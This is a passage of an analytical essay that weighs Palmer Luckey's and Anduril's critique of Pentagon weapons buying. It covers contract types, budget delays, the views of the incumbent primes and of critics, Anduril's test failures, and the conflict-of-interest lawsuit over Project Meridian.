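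### The reforms of the 1990s, and the people to carry them out

Mullins's most serious objection is that the government has already tried what the new defense companies recommend. In the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, Congress cut requirements for commercial companies and told officials to prefer commercial products where practicable. A Pentagon official said the act gave the department "95 percent" of what it needed to reform its buying. A 1996 law simplified purchases of information technology. Thirty years later, the Pentagon still struggles to buy new technology quickly.

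The objection is weaker than it sounds, because these laws had little effect on the purchases Luckey cares about. Carril and Duggan describe the simplified procedures for contracts under $100,000 as arguably the most significant change, and those contracts accounted for 0.7% of the Pentagon's contract spending. The laws didn't make companies develop major weapons with their own money. The failure of the 1990s reforms is a good reason to doubt that cutting paperwork is enough, but it is weak evidence about whether Luckey's model would work.

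Mullins's claim about staffing has stronger support. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce, the people who write, negotiate and supervise its contracts, shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. It grew by 21% from 2001 to 2015, but the money it had to manage grew by 43%. From 2015 to 2020 the workforce grew by 18% and the money by 41%.

In her example of what can go wrong, Northrop won a cost-plus contract in 1982 to run services at Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia, by bidding $13.9 million less than government employees would supposedly cost. Northrop's costs were higher than it bid, and the government paid $600,000 more than it would have paid its own staff. By then those staff had gone, so the government couldn't take the work back. Luckey could use this example against cost-plus contracts, since Northrop had little to lose by bidding too low.

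Understaffing may lead to more cost-plus contracts. Carril and Duggan cite a 2014 study by Warren, who argued that contracting officers with heavier workloads use more cost-plus and uncompeted contracts. Luckey's model would still require these officials. Someone at the Pentagon has to judge whether a finished drone works and whether its price is fair, and the seller doesn't have to show its costs as a cost-plus contractor does.

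### Who pays when a fixed price is wrong

Cost-plus contracts are less common than Luckey's criticism might suggest. Fixed-price contracts accounted for 72% of the money in Carril and Duggan's data between 1985 and 2001, and Mullins says that most major weapon programs today also use some form of fixed price. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that fixed-price-incentive contracts made up almost half of the $65 billion that major programs committed to contracts in 2019. Under these contracts, the government and the company share overruns up to a ceiling, and the company pays for everything above it.

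Luckey is right that the primes do more cost-plus work than other contractors. In 2000, 48% of the top five primes' contract actions were fixed-price, compared with 69% for all contractors. Cost-plus contracts are also most common in development, when engineers' decisions determine how hard a weapon will be to manufacture.

The Pentagon has switched between favoring cost-plus and fixed-price contracts several times. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara promoted fixed prices to make companies bear the risk of innovation. Companies bid too low, and costs overran anyway. Under Nixon, David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, brought back cost-plus and encouraged the Pentagon to test prototypes before buying. The Reagan administration returned to fixed prices, and in 1988, after more overruns, Congress restricted the use of fixed prices in development contracts above $10 million.

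Boeing's KC-46 tanker is the best-known recent case. In 2011 Boeing agreed to develop it under a contract that capped the government's share of the development bill at $4.9 billion. It also committed to prices for later batches of aircraft years before it had built the first plane. By the end of 2024 it had lost more than $7 billion on the program. Boeing delivered the first tanker in January 2019, well over a year late, and the cameras its crew uses to guide the refueling boom still needed a redesign.

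The fixed price was partly a success for taxpayers, who would have paid for most of Boeing's overrun under a cost-plus contract. But it didn't make Boeing work quickly, and the tanker didn't work properly when the Air Force received it.

Suppose a new weapon is equally likely to cost $100 million or $300 million to develop. Under a cost-plus contract with a 6% fee based on the average estimate of $200 million, the government pays $212 million on average. A cautious company might accept a fixed price only if it gets $250 million, so the government pays $38 million more than under cost-plus to avoid the risk. A reckless company might bid $150 million to win, and then lose $150 million if the work turns out to be hard. It may then cut corners or ask for help, and the government may have to provide it because it still needs the weapon. Because the Pentagon runs many programs, it can absorb a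 bad result on one more easily than most companies can. Cost-plus is therefore a reasonable choice when the technology is really uncertain, but it makes much less sense for the twentieth batch of a missile whose cost is well known.

The KC-46 isn't a fair test of Luckey's proposal, though, because Boeing promised a price before developing the aircraft to the government's specifications. Luckey wants companies to develop the weapon first and set the price once they know what it costs to build. That avoids Boeing's mistake, but someone still has to pay if the development goes badly. Mullins doubts that venture investors will keep doing so for weapons with no commercial use, and expects them to push companies toward products they can also sell to businesses, as Palantir did. Anduril is a counterexample so far, but its investors haven't yet faced a failure on the scale of the tanker.

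### Waiting for the money

Anduril traces the problem to long before the Last Supper. In its 2022 mission document, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document*, the company blames the planning and budgeting system that Defense Secretary McNamara introduced in the early 1960s, which it calls arguably the most influential defense reform ever enacted. McNamara, who had come from Ford, wanted efficiency and predictability. Anduril says he didn't expect major technological surprises from the Soviet Union, so planning years ahead seemed safe. But McNamara also championed fixed-price contracts, which is awkward for Anduril's argument.

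Under this system, each military service plans its spending about two years ahead, the Pentagon reviews the plans, and Congress then approves money for specific programs. Suppose an Army unit tries a new drone in March 2026 and wants a thousand of them. The budget for the year starting in October 2026 is already largely settled, so the Army would normally ask for money in the next one. If Congress passes that budget on time, which it often doesn't, the Army can place its order in October 2027, 19 months after the test. Officials can move some money between programs sooner, but larger transfers need approval from Congress. Sankar wants those transfers to take two months instead of two years.

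This delay affects finished products as much as it affects weapons still in development. Even if a company spends its own money to build a good drone and offers it at a low fixed price, the Army may have no budget to buy it. A large company can wait, but a start-up may run out of cash while waiting.

Development usually takes much longer than the budget process. In June 2025 GAO reported that major weapon programs expected to take almost 12 years, on average, from their official start to a first usable version. Fury's 556 days aren't comparable, since they end at a prototype's first flight. GAO put much of the blame on programs that settle their requirements at the start and then work through a long sequence of stages, while leading commercial companies build, test and revise in short cycles. Luckey would agree. But a government program could work in short cycles under either a cost-plus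 or a fixed-price contract, and a fixed-price contractor still has to wait if the Pentagon keeps changing its requirements.

The largest cost increase in that year's report came from Sentinel, the Air Force's new nuclear missile, which accounted for more than $36 billion of a $49 billion rise across the programs GAO compared. Sentinel's development contract is cost-plus, which seems to fit Luckey's critique, but much of the increase came from the silos and launch facilities, where the Air Force had badly underestimated the work. Luckey also says nuclear weapons are one of the few things the government should keep buying the old way.

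## How have incumbents, critics and the Pentagon answered him?

Christopher Calio, who runs RTX, thinks the new companies have yet to face the hard part, which is scaling up manufacturing. In December 2025 he told an annual defense forum in California that this is "an entirely different ball game" from designing something or building a prototype, according to the Financial Express' *Silicon Valley-backed defense firms face growing pains after hot streak*. Zach Shore of Hermeus, a start-up developing an uncrewed hypersonic jet, also said that most new companies have prototype contracts worth $10 million to $30 million and are far from running a major program with production targets.

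Calio is right about the difficulty, but the United States is also short of missiles that the primes designed and have been making for years. Luckey thinks the problem starts with the design. *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, October 2026) quotes him as wanting missiles that car factories can make and aircraft that tractor factories can make, as in the Second World War. Anduril hasn't yet shown that it can make weapons this way in large numbers, and its first Ohio-built Fury came off the line only in July 2026.

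The primes can also produce more when the government commits to buying more. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise production of Patriot's PAC-3 MSE interceptors from about 600 a year to 2,000 a year over seven years. This suggests that the lack of a long-term order was limiting production, at least for this missile.

Other established contractors have been friendlier. Chris Kubasik, chief executive of L3Harris, said the country needs both established and new companies. HII, the largest American military shipbuilder, has teamed up with the drone company Shield AI to build autonomous vessels.

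### Start-ups' 1.3%

The primes have lost little business so far. Govini, a defense analytics company, looked at Pentagon contracts with defense companies in the first three quarters of 2025. Start-ups received 1.3% of them, up from 0.6% a year earlier, while the primes' share held steady at 92%. European companies' share fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, about as much as the start-ups' share rose.

The 92% is much higher than the one-third share that other sources give for the five largest primes. Govini's figure is a share of only the contracts that went to defense companies, while the lower figure is a share of everything the Pentagon buys, including fuel and health care.

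If start-ups kept doubling their share every year, they would pass 10% in 2028, but doubling is much easier from 0.6% than from 5%. Trae Stephens, Anduril's chairman, said at the same forum that the Pentagon won't create ten new primes because "there's not enough money to go around".

Another count, from July 2026, shows how small the newcomers still are. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* found that nine notable AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their defense work in the last fiscal year, about 0.6% of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion.

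### Cheap drones and expensive software

Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Navy surface warfare officer, doubts both the military case and the business case for cheap weapons. In *A Skeptic's View of the Hype Machine and Business Model*, Panter (2025) calls Anduril a good company and accepts that the prime contractors have fallen behind on software and production rates. But he thinks Luckey and his supporters draw too many lessons from the war in Ukraine.

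Ukraine's cheap drones worked alongside sophisticated Western missiles, air defenses and intelligence. Its sea drones had to travel only a short distance from shore to reach Russian ships, whose crews were bad at defending the ships and controlling damage. In the Pacific, Panter says, large crewed warships would have to carry sea drones much of the way. He also points out that the American strikes on Iran needed stealth bombers and submarine-launched cruise missiles to deal with air defenses.

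This is a good objection to small, short-range drones. It is weaker against Anduril's other products, which include Fury and a cruise missile. Luckey also wants the Pentagon to refill its stocks of existing weapons such as the Tomahawk. He and Panter disagree more about how much of the budget should go to expensive weapons than about whether those weapons are useful.

Panter's business argument is that it is nearly impossible to get rich selling cheap hardware. The military needs a steady supply of cheap weapons only if it keeps using them up, which takes a major war. Traditional contractors keep their production lines open in peacetime by selling abroad, but allies can build simple weapons themselves. Once the Pentagon's warehouses are full, Luckey's company needs another source of income.

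He expects that source to be software. Large numbers of drones need a system to coordinate them, and the military won't want dozens of different systems. A company could sell its drones for little or no profit, become the supplier of that system and then charge for licenses and updates indefinitely.

Suppose the Army can buy 1,000 drones at $50,000 each and pay $10,000 a year per drone for software, or buy 1,000 drones from another company at $100,000 each with the software included. The first offer costs $50 million up front and the second costs $100 million. After five years the Army has paid the same either way, and after ten years the first offer has cost $150 million. By then the Army may find it hard to switch, because soldiers have trained on the software and other weapons depend on it.

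Luckey's claim of a 40% margin on mature products conflicts with this account, since it would mean that Anduril already profits from what it sells. But he didn't separate hardware from software, so the claim is limited evidence. His plan to keep developing new products is a better answer, because a company with a new missile every few years doesn't need to sell the old one forever, though it does need the Pentagon to keep wanting new ones.

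Luckey agrees with Panter that weapons need to work together. In the September interview that Terrill quoted, Luckey called for "unified command and control" and said every sensor should be able to serve every weapon, across the services and allied forces. That makes military sense, and it would also be very good for Anduril if the unified system were its own Lattice. The Pentagon's policy is to insist on interfaces that competitors can use, which can reduce the risk of depending on one company, but Panter doubts that this will make a large collection of rival systems work well together.

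He predicts that the industry will end up with six or seven primes instead of five. Stephens's remark about money is consistent with that prediction. If so, Luckey's criticism of how the Pentagon pays could still be right, but competition would protect taxpayers less than the number of start-ups suggests.

### Crashes, a fire and a charge of dirty fighting

Critics also question whether Anduril's products work. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures:

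- In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy test off California that used Anduril's software. Sailors warned that such failures could cost lives.
- That summer, a mechanical problem damaged Fury's engine during a ground test.
- In August, a test of Anvil, which intercepts other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.
- In Ukraine, soldiers from the country's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024, after some crashed or missed their targets.

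Reuters also found a gap between Anduril's claims and how some of its drones performed, after interviewing more than a dozen people, including former employees, military officials and people working with drones in Ukraine. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) relayed Reuters' conclusion that the drones had had "limited impact" in Ukraine.

These incidents don't establish a failure rate without the number of successful tests. Anduril says failures are a normal part of developing weapons by trial and error. This is a reasonable defense for the engine and the fire, because a company that tests early and often will break more things in public than one that spends years on analysis first. Under Luckey's model, the company is also supposed to pay for what it breaks.

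That defense is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones in combat. Anduril could still learn from those failures, but Luckey sells its weapons as finished products, and customers shouldn't have to discover that they don't work. The Navy test falls in between, since it was only a test but involved sailors and boats that other people were relying on.

Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, blamed the bad press partly on competitors. He told Albergotti that incumbents were right to try to lower Anduril's standing and that "they're gonna fight dirty". He compared this to what SpaceX faced when it entered a launch business dominated by military contractors. Rivals have a motive to spread bad news about Anduril, and some may have done so. But that doesn't affect how well the boats and drones work, and many of the people Reuters interviewed had direct experience of the products.

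Albergotti thought Anduril was doing very well if the worst criticism was that its products sometimes failed in testing. But he also noted a report by his colleague Ben Smith that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, had wondered aloud in 2025 whether Anduril was a real company or only made "toys". Smith cited one person who heard the remark.

The Pentagon has since made much larger commitments to Anduril, including the contract to produce Fury. Its officials can see test results that the public can't, so these commitments are some evidence that they didn't consider the failures disqualifying. They are weaker evidence about whether the Altius problems in Ukraine have been resolved.

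### The Pentagon takes up the argument

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has adopted much of Luckey's critique. On November 7, 2025, he announced changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons. He put senior officials in charge of whole groups of related weapons, with more authority to trade performance for speed, and told them to look for commercial products first. He also wanted competing suppliers to stay involved longer and large contractors to invest more of their own money. A month later, at the California forum, he said the Pentagon would move away from a culture the primes dominated.

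These are close to the changes Luckey asks for. However, Congress also told officials in 1994 to prefer commercial products, and the Pentagon kept buying major weapons in much the same way, so its contracts and spending are better evidence of change than its announcements.

The Army's agreement with Anduril in March 2026 is one of the clearest signs of change. It runs for five to ten years and combines about 120 to 130 existing orders, covering software, hardware and services. Each new order will have a firm fixed price. Anduril's Matt Steckman told Mathews that the goal was to move risk from the government to industry.

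The agreement is so far smaller than its $20 billion ceiling suggests. The first new order was worth $87 million, about 0.4% of the ceiling. The agreement mainly speeds up orders from Anduril. That helps with the delays Luckey complains about, but it may also lead the Army to choose Anduril for convenience when a competitor has something better. Panter's worry about being locked in also applies, because the Army is buying the software and hardware together.

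The cruise-missile agreements of May 2026 fit Luckey's argument better because they involve several companies. The Pentagon wants to buy more than 10,000 low-cost missiles from Anduril, Leidos, CoAspire and Zone 5 over three years starting in 2027. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Accelerates Low-Cost Strike Weapons Push Through New Commercial Partnerships*, Anduril's share is at least 3,000 Barracuda-500M missiles and more than 60 launch systems. Leidos, a long-established contractor, will make an initial 3,000 missiles.

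Anduril has put more than $40 million into a Southern California factory for its Barracuda missile and plans to move production to Ohio later. It designed the missile around commonly available parts so it could build large numbers without waiting for specialized suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top technology official, said this "commercial style of partnership" followed Hegseth's acquisition strategy. Michael Duffey, who oversees the Pentagon's weapons buying, wanted to show new companies that there would be long-term demand.

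Long-term demand matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to build a factory. If a production line costs $40 million, it adds about $13,000 to the cost of each missile when spread over 3,000 missiles. If the Pentagon buys only 300, it adds about $133,000 each, which could make a cheap missile expensive. Luckey's proposal for artillery shell plants rests on the same reasoning.

But the missile agreements are frameworks for future purchases, and the Pentagon still needs money from Congress to buy on this scale. If the orders arrive, they will test Calio's objection, because Anduril would have to deliver about 1,000 missiles a year and anyone could compare its output and prices with those of three competitors.

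In 2025 the Pentagon gave the traditional prime contractors large parts of its biggest programs, including a new Air Force fighter and the $175 billion Golden Dome missile defense project. Hegseth's changes have opened a larger market to companies like Anduril, but most of the money still goes to the traditional contractors.

Critics worry that faster buying will also mean less scrutiny. The Pentagon now favors "other transaction" agreements, which avoid many of the usual procurement rules. The simpler rules help start-ups that can't afford a large compliance department, but an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the agreements are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

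The new companies have also been building influence in Washington. The Bulletin found that the nine AI companies it studied increased their defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, though the five largest primes still spend far more. It also noted that Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, used to work at Anduril. His former job is a good reason to want the usual checks on the Army's agreement, though it doesn't show that the agreement was improper.

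### Luckey helps choose the weapons

Luckey's conflict of interest became much more direct on September 30, 2026, when Hegseth announced that Luckey, Elon Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich would lead Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (Demarest, 2026) reported that Emil Michael would help run it. Michael had said the previous December he wanted to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs".

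Hegseth asked the group to identify the weapons and technologies American forces will need and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Luckey's company, Anduril, sells such weapons. As McQue and Bowman (2026) noted in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could both benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons.

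The Navy's award to Anduril of up to $2.9 billion for submarine parts became public six days after the announcement. The Pentagon's response, according to Stanciuc, was "There's really nothing to see here". The Pentagon is probably right that the study didn't lead to the award, since a deal for a new shipyard takes much longer than six days to arrange. But its response doesn't address the larger problem that Luckey can now influence what the Pentagon buys next.

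This conflict of interest would matter even if Luckey acted in good faith. Someone who has spent nine years building autonomous weapons will probably believe in them and know less about the alternatives. Luckey's worry about incentives in private biodefense applies equally to a weapons maker advising his own customer.

One argument for including him anyway is that the Pentagon needs advice from people who know what companies can build, and most of them work for companies that want the contracts. The Federal Advisory Committee Act already addresses this conflict of interest by requiring committees with outside members to have a charter, a fair balance of views, and open meetings and records.

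The watchdogs CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued the Pentagon on November 2, 2026, saying it had ignored these requirements. Their *Complaint* (2026) says the group had already met at least twice in private. It argues that the law exists for exactly this kind of conflict, since both Luckey and Musk have large financial interests in major defense contractors.

The Pentagon says that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight said that the Pentagon was trying to present the committee as a contractor-like service, which didn't match Hegseth's memo (Federal News Network, *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026). The distinction could decide the case because the law covers committees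 that an agency establishes or controls, but may not cover a panel that a contractor organizes.

Hegseth's memo seems to support the watchdogs on this point, since he commissioned the study himself and set its task and deadline. Even if the Pentagon wins, MITRE's safeguards would need to be strict to be effective. Keeping Luckey out of discussions about Anduril's products wouldn't be enough, because a general recommendation to buy more autonomous aircraft would also help Anduril.

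The study had not reported by early December 2026. Its final findings are due on January 28, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to release a public version alongside a classified one.
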